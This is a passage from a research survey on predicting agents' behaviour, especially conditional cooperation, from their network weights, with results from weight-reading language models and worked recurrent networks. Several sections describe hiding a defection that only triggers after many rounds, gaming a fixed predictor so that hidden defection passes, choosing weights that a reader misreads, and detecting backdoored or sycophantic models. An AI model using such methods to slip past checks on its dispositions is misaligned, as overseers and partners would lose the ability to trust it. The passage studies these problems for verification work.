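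ProbeX was tested on a new collection of 14,000 models from five trees, some with hundreds of millions of weights. For image classifiers, ProbeX had to predict whether the model had been trained on each of 100 classes. It was right 71 to 89% of the time, depending on the tree. A predictor based on the seven summary statistics got 63% on one tree and 50 to 52% on the other three, so the features that worked well on tiny networks were almost useless on those three. For image generators, ProbeX could identify subjects that had not appeared in its own training. It picked the right one of 30 new subjects 90% of the time, and the right one of 150 about half the time.

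ProbeX does not work on a tree it was not trained on. In their 2026 survey, Han and colleagues say that building a predictor that handles many different architectures and respects their symmetries is still a largely unsolved problem.

### Predicting how well a policy performs

Work on agents is closer to the problem of cooperation. An agent's performance is usually measured by its return, the total reward it collects in an episode. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict a policy's return. One of their tasks was Cart Pole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They generated 1,000 random policies and ran each for 100 episodes to obtain the labels. Their predictor gives a policy 20 learned artificial situations, called "probing states", and estimates its return from the probabilities the policy assigns to the two possible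 actions in each.

If a policy has no hidden layer, probing it is equivalent to reading its weights. Such a policy responds to a state s with the weighted sum θ · s, where θ is its list of weights. A predictor that received θ directly would also begin by computing weighted sums of θ, so a suitable set of probing states gives the predictor the same sums. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) points out that with even one hidden layer, many different weight settings produce the same behavior, and that probing then has a clear advantage.

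Harb and colleagues tested this by repeatedly adjusting new policies to raise their predicted return. They had trained the predictor only on policies with returns of 30 or less, out of a possible 100. Policies with a hidden layer became close to optimal when the predictor used probing states, but the method failed when it used raw weights. The success with probing states shows that following the predictor led to better policies, but doesn't by itself show that it predicted each policy's return accurately.

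*Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) had more success with raw weights. It trained three kinds of predictor. V(θ) estimates the return of a policy with weights θ from the start of an episode, V(s, θ) estimates it from situation s, and Q(s, a, θ) estimates it after action a in that situation. In Swimmer, where a simulated worm has to move forward, V(θ) alone was used to train new policies without hidden layers. These had a return of 297, compared with 225 for the best policy the predictor had learned from. For policies with hidden layers, this worked only in the simplest environments. None of the three predictors led to a good policy in the Reacher task, and the paper reports that the approach works less well as the number of weights grows.

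Shared ancestry may explain some of the disagreement over raw weights. Harb and colleagues used independently generated policies, whereas Faccio and colleagues mostly used successive versions of a single policy with random noise added. Horwitz's experiment suggests that the second kind of collection is much easier to learn from.

Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, combined the two approaches, using 200 probing states for policies with two hidden layers of 256 units. The predictor also worked for policies with a different architecture. They could copy a near-optimal policy from its actions in just three learned states in Swimmer and five in Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot.

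*Leveraging weights signals* (Moulin and Elbers, 2025) predicted how well game-playing agents would do on levels they had never seen. In a simple maze game, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.94 using raw weights and 0.89 using summary statistics. In Coinrun, a more varied platform game, the correlations were only 0.42 and 0.57, respectively, and even the higher one accounts for only about a third of the variation in scores. The most useful statistics also differed between the games, so a predictor for one game may not work for another. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (2026) represents each policy by a sample of the situations it met and the actions it took, rather than by its weights.

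### From performance to cooperation

Return is an average, so it can hide a single important encounter. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), suppose an agent meets only cooperators, cooperates with 999 of them and defects against one. Its average payoff is 3.002 instead of 3. A predictor would need to be extremely precise to detect this difference. The defection would also register as slightly better performance, because return excludes the partners' losses. Labeling networks by their partners' average payoff would account for those losses, but a serious defection could still be hard to detect. Even if the betrayed partner loses 100, the partners' average only falls from 3 to 2.897.

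A predictor would be useful for situations that nobody thought to try, since anyone who knows which situation matters can run the network in it. Probing states help little here, because the predictor's estimate depends only on the policy's actions in those states. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* notes that weight changes that preserve these actions have no effect on the evaluation, which is an advantage in that work because it removes irrelevant differences. But an agent can cooperate in every probing state and defect elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues' negative result about black-box testing therefore applies to this kind of predictor even when it has the weights, because it uses only the network's outputs. Three probing states were enough in Swimmer presumably because good swimming policies resemble one another, and a policy with a deliberate exception need not resemble any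 network the predictor was trained on.

Predictors also learn features of their training networks that have little to do with behavior. Atkinson tested this by scrambling the units in some networks without changing their connections to match, which should have destroyed what the networks had learned. The predictor still named the original object far more often than chance, though less often than before, so it relied partly on patterns in the weights that accompany a behavior without producing it. It also did poorly on networks that recognized two kinds of object instead of one: its top two guesses were the correct pair in only 1.4% of cases, although chance is close to zero. Similarly, a predictor trained on one laboratory's cooperators might learn to recognize that laboratory's training methods, and then reject a cooperator from elsewhere or accept a defector trained in the same way.

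The results on ancestry can be used to estimate when conditional cooperation would earn more than defection. Suppose a predictor of cooperative dispositions were as accurate as Horwitz's linear predictor, with errors equally common for cooperators and defectors. Within one Model Tree, its recognition rate would be 0.844 and its miss rate 0.156, and conditional cooperation would earn more than defection if at least about 12% of the population were conditional cooperators. With unrelated networks, the rates would be 0.502 and 0.498. A defector would then earn 2.99 from each conditional cooperator, while conditional cooperators would earn 2.25 from one another, so defection would earn more in any population.

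A zoo for cooperation would also need reliable labels. As Atkinson observes, researchers rarely know whether an existing network has the property they want to predict, so they have to train networks to have it and hope that the predictor generalizes. Even simple rules can require many examples. In one of Atkinson's experiments, small networks learned to accept either any string of a's or only those of even length, and the predictor needed more than 100,000 such networks to tell the two rules apart reliably. A counterpart's designer may also have thought of kinds of defection that the zoo's makers did not, and the zoo would contain no examples of these.

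That designer could also use the predictor directly to train the agent. Moulin and Elbers added their predictor's score to the training objective of new agents, keeping the predictor fixed, and the agents performed better on unseen levels. However, Harb and colleagues warn that raising a predicted score can lead to policies unlike those the predictor learned from, and they recommend checking actual performance during optimization. A dishonest designer would have no reason to check, and could leave the weights that cause a defection unchanged while adjusting the others until the score looked good. The same danger arises for backdoor detectors, which researchers also train on model zoos.

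Two honest parties could reduce the population problem by fine-tuning their agents from the same public model. This would often be practical, since Horwitz and colleagues found that 20 trees account for half of the roughly 250,000 public models they analyzed. Training ProbeX on a new tree takes less than ten minutes, but someone would first have to produce hundreds or thousands of agents from the shared model and determine how each one treats its partners.

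## Language models that read weights

A predictor trained on a model zoo answers only one kind of question, and it needs a new zoo for each family of networks. Language models might avoid both limits because they accept questions in ordinary language and have learned much about neural networks from their training text. In late 2026, researchers tried training a language model specifically to process weights. They also tried pasting weights into the prompt of a general-purpose model and asking what the network does.

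### Simulating a network step by step

A basic test of a model that reads weights is whether it can predict a network's output for a single input. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, tried to teach Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, to do this for tiny transformers, which share the basic design of most language models. Each transformer had about 2,000 weights and sorted sequences of four symbols into ten classes.

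Kabra and colleagues converted each row of every weight matrix into a token, the unit in which a language model processes text, rather than writing the weights out as digits. They tagged each token with the matrix it came from. Every training step used a different small transformer, so memorizing particular networks would not help.

The language model's first task was to compute dot products, which means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Most of a neural network's computation consists of dot products. The model's accuracy stayed near chance (10%) for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%, but it never learned the task without the tags.

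The next task was to compute a whole block in a single pass through the language model. The block computes h + W₂ · GELU(W₁ · h), where h is the input list of numbers, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Accuracy rose to 45% and stopped there. Because the block adds h to the result of the matrix calculation, h alone reveals part of the answer, and a classifier that used only h got 45.1%. The language model had learned to rely on the same shortcut and never learned to use the matrices.

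Network A from the background section shows on a small scale what the model failed to do. To predict A's action at x = 0, one multiplies and adds to get 0 and 1 for the two hidden units. One then applies relu, which changes nothing here, and multiplies again to get 0 for "cooperate" and 1 for "defect". Each step is easy, but the second multiplication depends on the result of the first.

Kabra and colleagues therefore split the work between the language model and ordinary code. For each simulated run, the model made five passes, one for each multiplication by a weight matrix, and the code carried out the steps in between. After training in four stages of increasing difficulty, the system was right 99.0% of the time on transformers not used in training. The model had access to all the same transformer weights when its accuracy was stuck at 45%, so the bottleneck was chaining the operations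 rather than access to the numbers.

Simulation alone is of little use to a prospective partner, who can run the network instead. It is useful as a foundation for answering questions that no single run can settle, such as whether a network contains a backdoor, which Kabra and colleagues went on to study. The method is also limited to small networks for now. Kabra and colleagues expect injecting whole matrices to become impractical beyond a few million weights.

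### Naming the game

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) printed the weights of four small game-playing networks as text and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with no special training, which game each network played. Each network had 17,253 weights and played a simplified version of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man or Freeway on a 10 × 10 grid. The prompt, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, allowed "no code execution, no calculator, nothing to run". Astra named all four games without being given a list of candidates, and reported 99% confidence in its answer for Breakout.

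This was one of eight experiments that Takehi and colleagues presented together as "weight-space programming". They gave Astra very different kinds of access:

| Task | Weights | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | Raw weights only | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 23,824 | Raw weights only | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a driving policy that gets stuck | 171,664 | Raw weights and a recording of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
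| Write networks for three games | 20,486 | Game rules and code, no tools | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Name the language of a small text model and find the parts that copy earlier text | 7.2 million | Python | Right for all three models |
| Tell a sycophantic language model from an honest one | 270 million | Python | Failed in all four attempts |
| The same, with a view of some activations | 270 million | Python and up to 16 test texts | 3 of 3 |
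| Write a Go-playing network | 1.5 million | Python and up to 50 batches of runs | Beat conventionally trained networks |
| Improve a language model at math | 800 million | Python and up to 50 batches of runs | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that readers of the summary would think the math result came from looking at raw weights. Astra read raw weights without tools only in the first three tasks in the table, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. Every experiment on a real language model used Python. Honnibal argues that one technique working on both small and large networks would suggest a deep ability, but that Astra used separate techniques for the two.

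The math result is particularly weak evidence that anyone can predict behavior from weights, because Astra could observe the model's behavior. The model often got stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote short texts with and without repetition, found a direction in the activations that separated them, and edited the weights to suppress it. Goedecke (2026) says in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent human researcher would have done the same. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is equivalent to a special case of activation steering, an existing technique that changes a model's behavior by shifting its activations in a chosen direction.

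The sycophancy test is the closest of the eight to the problem of cooperation, because it concerns a disposition: telling users what they want to hear. Astra could not identify sycophancy from weights, even with Python. It chose correctly in all three pairs once it could see the models' attention patterns, which show which earlier words a model draws on. However, Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

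In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) had more success with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the sycophantic model in each pair from weights alone in all six attempts. Unlike Astra, Opus was given models that Kundu had trained, along with their vocabulary. The six attempts covered only three pairs, so they provide less evidence than six separate pairs would. An agent deciding whether to cooperate usually has to judge one unfamiliar model, which is harder than choosing between two related ones.

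### What the first layer gives away

Goedecke's explanation for the game result begins with the input. Each network has 500 inputs, one for every grid cell in each of five channels, which the prompt labels: the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Every input connects to 32 hidden units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights are in the first layer, and each of these corresponds to a known grid cell and channel.

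Three lines of Python can turn these weights into a heatmap of the cells that matter most. In the Breakout heatmap, the agent appears as a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves, and the Pac-Man heatmap shows the maze. Goedecke thinks anyone could name at least three of the four games from the unlabeled heatmaps. He finds only the mental arithmetic superhuman, since Astra had to estimate the same quantities without running code.

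Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 attempts, three for each network. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models did no better than chance, so their answers had come from the weights and not from the wording of the prompt.

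Such controls are necessary because a model can be confident in a guess. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight game networks with shuffled weights, with a median confidence of 80%. Tests also need to be repeated. Willison ran a much smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop and reported that it recognized Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In 132 attempts run at the Turing Institute, the same model was right only 50 times, though it did worse on shuffled weights, with 17 correct answers in 116 attempts.

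Goworek and colleagues also explain why the heatmaps look like the games. Training adjusts the weights on an input only if that input is sometimes active, so a cell that no object ever enters keeps its small starting weights. The first layer is therefore close to a record of where things appeared during training. It is better evidence of what an agent has experienced than of what it chooses to do, since an agent that learned to cooperate in a game may have seen much the same situations as one that learned to defect.

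Kundu tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could identify a game from a network's weights when the input had no spatial layout. The networks played four Atari games, taking the console's 128 bytes of memory as input. Claude named three of the four games and was right in 14 of 20 attempts overall. Layout is therefore not the only clue, but published lists show which byte holds each object's position, which gave Claude another way to recognize a game. It also identified all ten untrained networks as untrained.

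### Where things are and what they do

Goworek and colleagues tested how much a model can read beyond layout by training networks on three more games and asking Astra about each one three times. One game was Whac-A-Mole, and they invented the other two. All three used the same grid and channels as before.

In this version of Whac-A-Mole, moles appear in nine fixed holes, and the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "no-op" action, which normally does nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time. An earlier network, trained for less time, used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But Astra incorrectly described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them, and "no-op" as the action it avoided.

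In the second game, the agent is an asteroid that tries to hit a spaceship on the bottom row while the ship fires at it. Astra correctly described an agent that moves down and sideways through moving hazards toward a target on the bottom row. It also found that "up" has the same effect as doing nothing. It did not identify the hazards as the ship's shots, and it called the game Frogger all three times.

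The third game is a shooter in which the agent is confined to the middle row and fires with "up" and "down". In one of three runs, Astra reasoned that these two actions had strong weights although the agent never left its row, so they must do something other than move it. It concluded with 64% confidence that they fired at targets above and below. In the other two runs, it concluded that the targets were things to catch. It never inferred that a missed shot wraps around the board and can hit the agent.

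Some of these mistakes count more against weight reading than others. Who fires the hazards is a fact about the game, and a network can dodge them well without representing that fact. The mistake about "no-op" is more serious because it concerns the agent's own behavior. Astra predicted that the agent would avoid the action that earns its reward. Astra also failed to predict behavior when Goworek and colleagues tested it on poisoned language models, where it could often tell which model was suspicious but never what the model did.

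### Networks that follow a plan

Predictions of behavior were far better for networks that language models had written. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a Breakout network from the game's rules and source code. They then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately to translate the network into a Python program. Both models could analyze the weights with code but were told not to run the network, or any layer of it, on an input.

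Each program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. Over 1,000 games, both programs averaged 502.9 points, the same as the network. Both models also found that two units track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle toward that column. Neither found any connection to the bricks, which the network ignores. One translation took about four minutes and the other about six.

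The models could do this even without the game's rules, and they did equally well on weaker networks. They translated one network that scored 14 points and another that scored only 1, and reproduced both networks' flaws in every state tested. A reader with this ability could tell a prospective partner what the agent will do in each situation, including those nobody has tried.

These networks are unusually easy to read, however, because they are essentially computer programs written as weights. Astra's network uses about 4% of its weights, and these are large enough, with a median size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000, that its units act as on/off switches. A comparable network that learned by trial and error uses nearly all of its weights, with a median size of 0.08. It was not written from a plan, and its behavior may depend on many small contributions.

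*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) compares constructed and learned weights more directly. Astra solved all 448 test cases in which the weights determine the correct answer exactly. Some of these networks had several counters and a small state machine, with units shuffled and rescaled to hide the design. As the tasks became harder, Astra's pass rate stayed at 100% on constructed weights but fell from 100% to 84% on learned weights. The 84% figure comes from only six families of tasks, so its exact size is unreliable.

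Astra could also convert some trained networks into a different architecture that gives the same outputs. This shows that it can do the arithmetic, but the new network may be just as hard to understand as the old one. Someone deciding whether to cooperate needs a description of the network's behavior, and producing one is a different task from conversion.

### Correct arithmetic, wrong interpretation

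Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, separated these two tasks with a simple change to an image classifier. The network had about 127,000 weights and sorted photographs from CIFAR-10, a well-known collection with ten classes. In the collection's standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals. With the outputs in this order, Claude Opus 5.5 could name the collection from the weights without tools, and in another run it matched all ten class names to the correct outputs.

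Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. Claude correctly found that these four outputs form a group, which it could only have learned from the weights. But it said that the groups matched the standard order and used that order to interpret them. It mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse, and it was wrong about all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted.

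Unfamiliar subjects led to similar errors. One network classified satellite images of land with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude identified it, with 70% confidence, as a classifier of animal photographs. Claude correctly linked a "dark green" feature to output 4 but labeled that output "frog" when the class was trees. Kundu found the same reliance on likely answers when Claude read the weights of three text models, trained respectively on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters and English. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts.

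Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, and following about 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader. The prompts also withheld the meaning of the outputs. Two agents that want to cooperate could agree in advance which output means "cooperate", so renumbering the outputs would not by itself fool either of them. Language models' tendency to fill gaps with the most familiar answer is harder to remove. If an agent resembles a well-known cooperative one, a language model may assume, perhaps confidently, that it behaves the same way.

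Ahmed proposes a more direct test, in which the model receives a network and one input and has to calculate the exact outputs. Kabra and colleagues needed five passes and outside code to do this, even for a network of 2,000 weights. A general-purpose model with Python could do the arithmetic easily, but it would still have to choose which calculations answer the question.

### A benchmark for reading

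*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests what language models can do with a network's weights when they may use code but may not run the network. Ten of its 42 tasks test reading the weights. A language model might have to identify the environment a small policy was trained in, find the parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns, or work out what concept further training added to a network. It can analyze the weights numerically, while monitoring software looks for attempts to run the network.

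To prevent models from relying on remembered details of public networks, the benchmark generates its networks afresh and rearranges their hidden units without changing what they compute. Scores run from 0 to 1 and, for reading, mainly reflect accuracy:

| Model | Reading score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.928 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.744 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.671 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.656 |
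| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.470 |

These scores are lower bounds, because any run flagged by the monitoring software scores zero until a person reviews it, and nobody had reviewed the flagged runs yet. Each model attempted each task only once or twice, so small differences, such as the one between Haiku and Sonnet, may be due to chance. GPT-6.1-sol leads by a large margin, and its score suggests that the best models can already handle most questions of this kind when they have code to do the arithmetic.

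The models did much worse on another part of the benchmark, which tested whether they could judge what a network is capable of. They had to decide whether a requested improvement was impossible because the network had never learned the skill, or difficult because something was blocking it. The three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500, about the same as guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.260. Similarly, an agent that appears unable to defect may have the ability but not be using it.

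Network size remains a problem for any approach that puts the weights into a prompt. In Kundu's most compact format with three decimals, each weight takes about 2.6 tokens, so a network with a billion weights would need 2.6 billion tokens. A language model that can run code avoids this limit, since a program can summarize a matrix without printing it, but the model then receives only the results of the calculations it runs.

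### From purpose to behavior

So far, language models predict a trained network's task more reliably than its behavior, but conditional cooperation depends on predicting behavior. Network A and the altered version of it that always defects were built for the same game and have identical weights into their hidden units. A language model reading their weights could describe the game perfectly for both and still be unable to tell which one always defects.

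The Turing Institute's test also had far too few trials for high-stakes use. A reader with a 22% error rate would still get 12 out of 12 answers right about one time in twenty, even if each answer concerned a different network, and the test used only four networks. As the break-even calculation showed, even a 6% miss rate can be too high when betrayal causes a very large loss.

A more relevant test would use networks that all play the same game with different strategies, and the language model would have to predict how each one responds to its partner's moves.

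## Reading a repeated-game strategy out of a small network

In a repeated game between two agents, each can base its next move on how the other has behaved so far. A policy for choosing these moves is usually called a strategy. Two strategies can produce the same moves for many rounds before they differ, so someone reading a strategy from a network has to work out what the agent remembers as well as how it responds.

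### Tit-for-tat, grim and one weight

Suppose a network plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with three inputs. The input f is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. In later rounds, c is 1 if the counterpart cooperated in the previous round, and d is 1 if it defected. The network is recurrent, which means that its hidden units can also receive values from the previous round. It has two hidden units, and both start at zero:

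h1 = relu(c + f)

h2 = relu(d + w · previous h2)

The score for cooperating is h1, the score for defecting is 2 · h2, and the agent takes the action with the higher score. Here is what it does if the counterpart defects only in round 2:

| Round | Counterpart's previous move | h1 | h2 if w = 0 | Action | h2 if w = 1 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 0 | Cooperate | 0 | Cooperate |
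| 2 | Cooperated | 1 | 0 | Cooperate | 0 | Cooperate |
| 3 | Defected | 0 | 1 | Defect | 1 | Defect |
| 4 | Cooperated | 1 | 0 | Cooperate | 1 | Defect |
| 5 | Cooperated | 1 | 0 | Cooperate | 1 | Defect |

With w = 0, the agent plays tit-for-tat, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* defines as cooperating first and then imitating the counterpart's previous move. With w = 1, h2 counts the counterpart's defections and never goes down. After the first defection, the score for defecting is at least 2 and the score for cooperating is at most 1, so the agent defects for the rest of the game, a strategy called grim.

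Between 0 and 1, the agent's behavior is more sensitive to changes in w near 1 than near 0. For any w up to 1/3, the agent plays exactly tit-for-tat. With w = 0.9, it resumes cooperating after a single defection is followed by seven cooperative moves in a row, because 2 × 0.9⁷ is just below 1. With w = 0.99, this takes 69 cooperative moves, and with w = 1, the agent never resumes cooperating.

### A defection that starts in round 11

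Now set w to 0 and add two more hidden units:

h3 = relu(previous h3 + c)

h4 = relu(previous h3 − 8)

The score for defecting becomes 2 · h2 + 10 · h4. Against a counterpart that always cooperates, the network behaves as follows:

| Round | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
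| 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

The agent first defects in round 11. Since h3 never falls, it then defects in every later round.

Tests on short histories miss this because the agent plays exactly like tit-for-tat in its first ten rounds, whatever the counterpart does. Of the 2,047 possible histories of up to ten moves by the counterpart, only one, ten cooperative moves in a row, reveals the difference. Longer tests would find this defection easily, because the counter does not require the cooperative moves to be consecutive. But changing the 8 to 8,000 would delay the first defection to round 8,003.

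A reader can find the defection in the weights, without testing the agent, by working backward from the score for defecting. That score includes 10 times h4, which is positive only when the previous h3 is above 8, and h3 adds up cooperative moves and never subtracts. These facts determine the round in which the agent starts defecting.

Language models can already do this kind of reasoning on harder examples. In one task in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, GPT-6 Astra received recurrent networks with about 650 numbers and six counters, and had to find how many steps each output takes to repeat. Some cycles lasted more than 10 trillion steps, but a permitted run covered only 1,024. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and calculated how the periods combine. It was right about all 20 networks without running any of them. However, it had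 Python, and a program had written the networks with weights that make exact calculation easy.

Long memory is common among repeated-game strategies. Of the 164 strategies used in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, 88 depend on the entire history of play. Some of these use the opponent's first few moves as a handshake that determines how they play afterward. Others are as simple as grim, which only tracks whether the opponent has ever defected.

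### Recovering strategies from 1,218 weights

Crayton tested whether a language model could read strategies of this kind. The networks have the same three inputs as the worked example but 32 hidden units. Each hidden unit can receive the previous values of all 32. That gives 96 weights from the inputs, 1,024 between hidden units and 64 to the two outputs, plus 34 constants.

Each network implements a state machine, which specifies, for each state, an action and the next state after each possible move by the opponent. Tit-for-tat and grim both have two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. In grim, no move by the opponent leads from the defecting state back to the cooperating one.

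The reader was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a mid-sized open model. It received the weights as text and had to answer in a single reply, without tools and without running the network. Crayton adapted the tasks from Takehi and colleagues so that a program could check every answer exactly.

In the first task, the model had to give the network's action after each of 15 histories: the empty one and every sequence of up to three opponent moves. In the second, it had to write down the whole state machine, which Crayton then compared with the network on every sequence of up to ten moves. The table counts replies that were entirely correct:

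| Task | Compiled weights | Disguised weights | Trained weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give all 15 actions | 21 of 21 | 13 of 15 | Not tested | 34 of 36 |
| Recover the state machine | 22 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 18 of 18 | 62 of 66 |

Guessing would get all 15 actions right about once in 33,000 attempts. Both incorrect replies concerned the same network and gave the right actions shifted by one position. In the second task, the only substantive error was a 36-state machine for a strategy that needs two states. The model ran out of space before answering in three of the 120 replies that Crayton collected for reading and repair.

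Recognizing famous strategies cannot explain these results. In the first task, the model was right in 10 of 12 replies about unnamed, randomly generated machines and in all six replies about networks with shuffled weights. It also predicted actions more accurately than it named strategies, getting the name right in 30 of 36 replies. In the previous section, by contrast, language models named the game a network was playing far more reliably than they described the agent's behavior.

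In other tests, language models read constructed weights more accurately than trained ones, so the results on trained weights are especially useful. The trained networks here learned to imitate the target strategy by gradient descent, and the language model recovered all six machines in all three attempts. But training failed to reproduce the two largest machines exactly, so Crayton could not test the language model on trained versions of them. A network that learned by playing for rewards might not contain such a tidy strategy.

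The scoring also has a small gap because it checks only histories of up to ten moves. If two state machines have at most 12 states between them and agree on all of those histories, they agree on every longer one too, but a trained network need not be a small state machine. If the 8 in the counter network were changed to a 9, the first defection would move to round 12, and a check of this length would not distinguish the network from tit-for-tat. A model that answered "tit-for-tat" would then get full marks for a wrong answer.

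### Simpler ways to get the same answer

Crayton compared the language model with simpler methods. Basic statistics of the weights were enough to determine how many states a machine has, but not which strategy it plays. In the compiled networks, an n-state machine uses 2n + 1 hidden units that both receive and send a signal, so counting these units gives n. The disguise changed the counts but not their order. A set of 22 summary statistics could not distinguish tit-for-tat from grim, or either of them from a network with shuffled weights.

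Running the network was much more informative. Crayton wrote a search program that tried out state machines and kept changes that better matched the network's observed behavior. The program knew the number of states in advance. How many of the eight machines it recovered depended on how many times it could query the network:

| Queries | Machines recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 8 |
| 4 | 1 of 8 |
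| 16 | 5 of 8 |
| 64 | 6 of 8 |
| 256 | 8 of 8 |

This is a weak competitor, as Crayton acknowledges, because more efficient query methods exist, such as the one in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017). Anyone with the weights can also query a network of this size 256 times almost instantly. So for small machines without rare exceptions, the language model provides little that testing would not. Reading the weights would be more valuable for something like the counter network, but none of Crayton's tasks included one.

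Systems other than language models can also recover a program from a network. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that converts a recurrent network into a state machine, then looks for a short formula that reproduces it. The system turned networks into working Python code for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. It does not draw on text written by people, so it cannot default to a familiar answer as language models tend to do.

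### How far the result carries

Crayton's study is the closest test so far of whether a network's strategy can be read from its weights, as conditional cooperation requires. All the networks play the same kind of game, and the task is to determine how each one responds to its counterpart. But the 66 replies about state machines cover only 22 networks and eight strategies, and all come from one language model.

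The networks are also small enough, with one hidden layer and 1,218 weights, for a reader to follow every path from input to output. Claude Opus 5.5 apparently did not do this when Ahmed gave it image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and no tools. It reported reading the first and last layers closely and sampling the ones between, and several of its claims about those middle layers were wrong. Small strategies can still be strong. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes several compact trained strategies that won tournaments against more than 170 others. However, an agent that negotiates in ordinary language is unlikely to reduce to a few states.

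The disguised weights are a mild test, because nobody chose the reordering, rescaling and padding of the hidden units to mislead this language model. A dishonest designer could try many versions of a network on the same model and submit one that the model misreads.

No agent acted on the readings either, and acting on a prediction can change what happens next. *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players*, by Taiji and Ikegami, describes an early simulation in which each player trained a recurrent network to predict its opponent from past moves, then chose the moves the network predicted would score highest. Such a player learned tit-for-tat perfectly and cooperated with it. When two such players met, each starting with a model of the other as tit-for-tat, cooperation soon broke down, and after 210 rounds both always defected. Hutter's transparent agents could sustain cooperation only if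 their learning took the other's learning into account. Ordinary learners that started from nearly the same cooperative policies cooperated at first, then gradually stopped rewarding cooperation.

### Finding a fault

The model did much worse when it had to find a mistake in a strategy. Crayton started with networks that played optimally against a described mix of opponents and changed the action in one state. The change had to lower the network's score by at least a tenth of the difference between the scores of the best strategy and the best one that always plays the same move. Given the weights and the description of the opponents, the model had to name the first round in which the network goes wrong and correct the weights.

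It located the fault in 5 of 18 replies, repaired the network in 4, and did both in only 2. An automated search that started from the faulty network repaired none of the six networks after 1,000 exact evaluations and one after 10,000.

The low scores are surprising because the model could do both halves of the task separately. It could usually recover a strategy from weights, and when it could answer with a state machine, it found the best strategy against a given mix of opponents in all 20 cases. In 17 of those cases, no well-known strategy was optimal, and in the median case 10,000 rounds of automated search closed only 17% of the gap between never adapting and playing optimally. The model had more trouble putting a strategy into weights, succeeding in 18 of 20 cases when it listed only the nonzero weights and in 13 when it had to write out all of them.

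To find the fault, the model could have recovered the network's strategy, worked out the best one and compared the two. Perhaps it did not try this, or perhaps the machines were too large, since the optimal strategies could have up to 15 states.

The wording of the prompt accounts for part of the failure. An exact repair requires changing two output weights, so that a hidden unit supports one action instead of the other. The prompt described the network as "changed in one output", and the median reply changed only one weight. When Crayton reworded the prompt, the median reply changed two weights, but only 2 of 18 replies repaired the network.

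Models do better when a fault leaves a visible mark. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights correctly identified the damaged matrix in a copy of itself. The damage had raised the largest weight in the affected rows from 0.071 to 10.1, so comparing weight sizes was enough to find it. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Astra repaired all 34 networks in which someone had overwritten several hidden units, because the original units came in symmetrical groups and Astra could infer the missing ones from those still intact. Crayton's faulty networks have no such mark, since each still plays a coherent strategy that is wrong only for the given payoffs and opponents.

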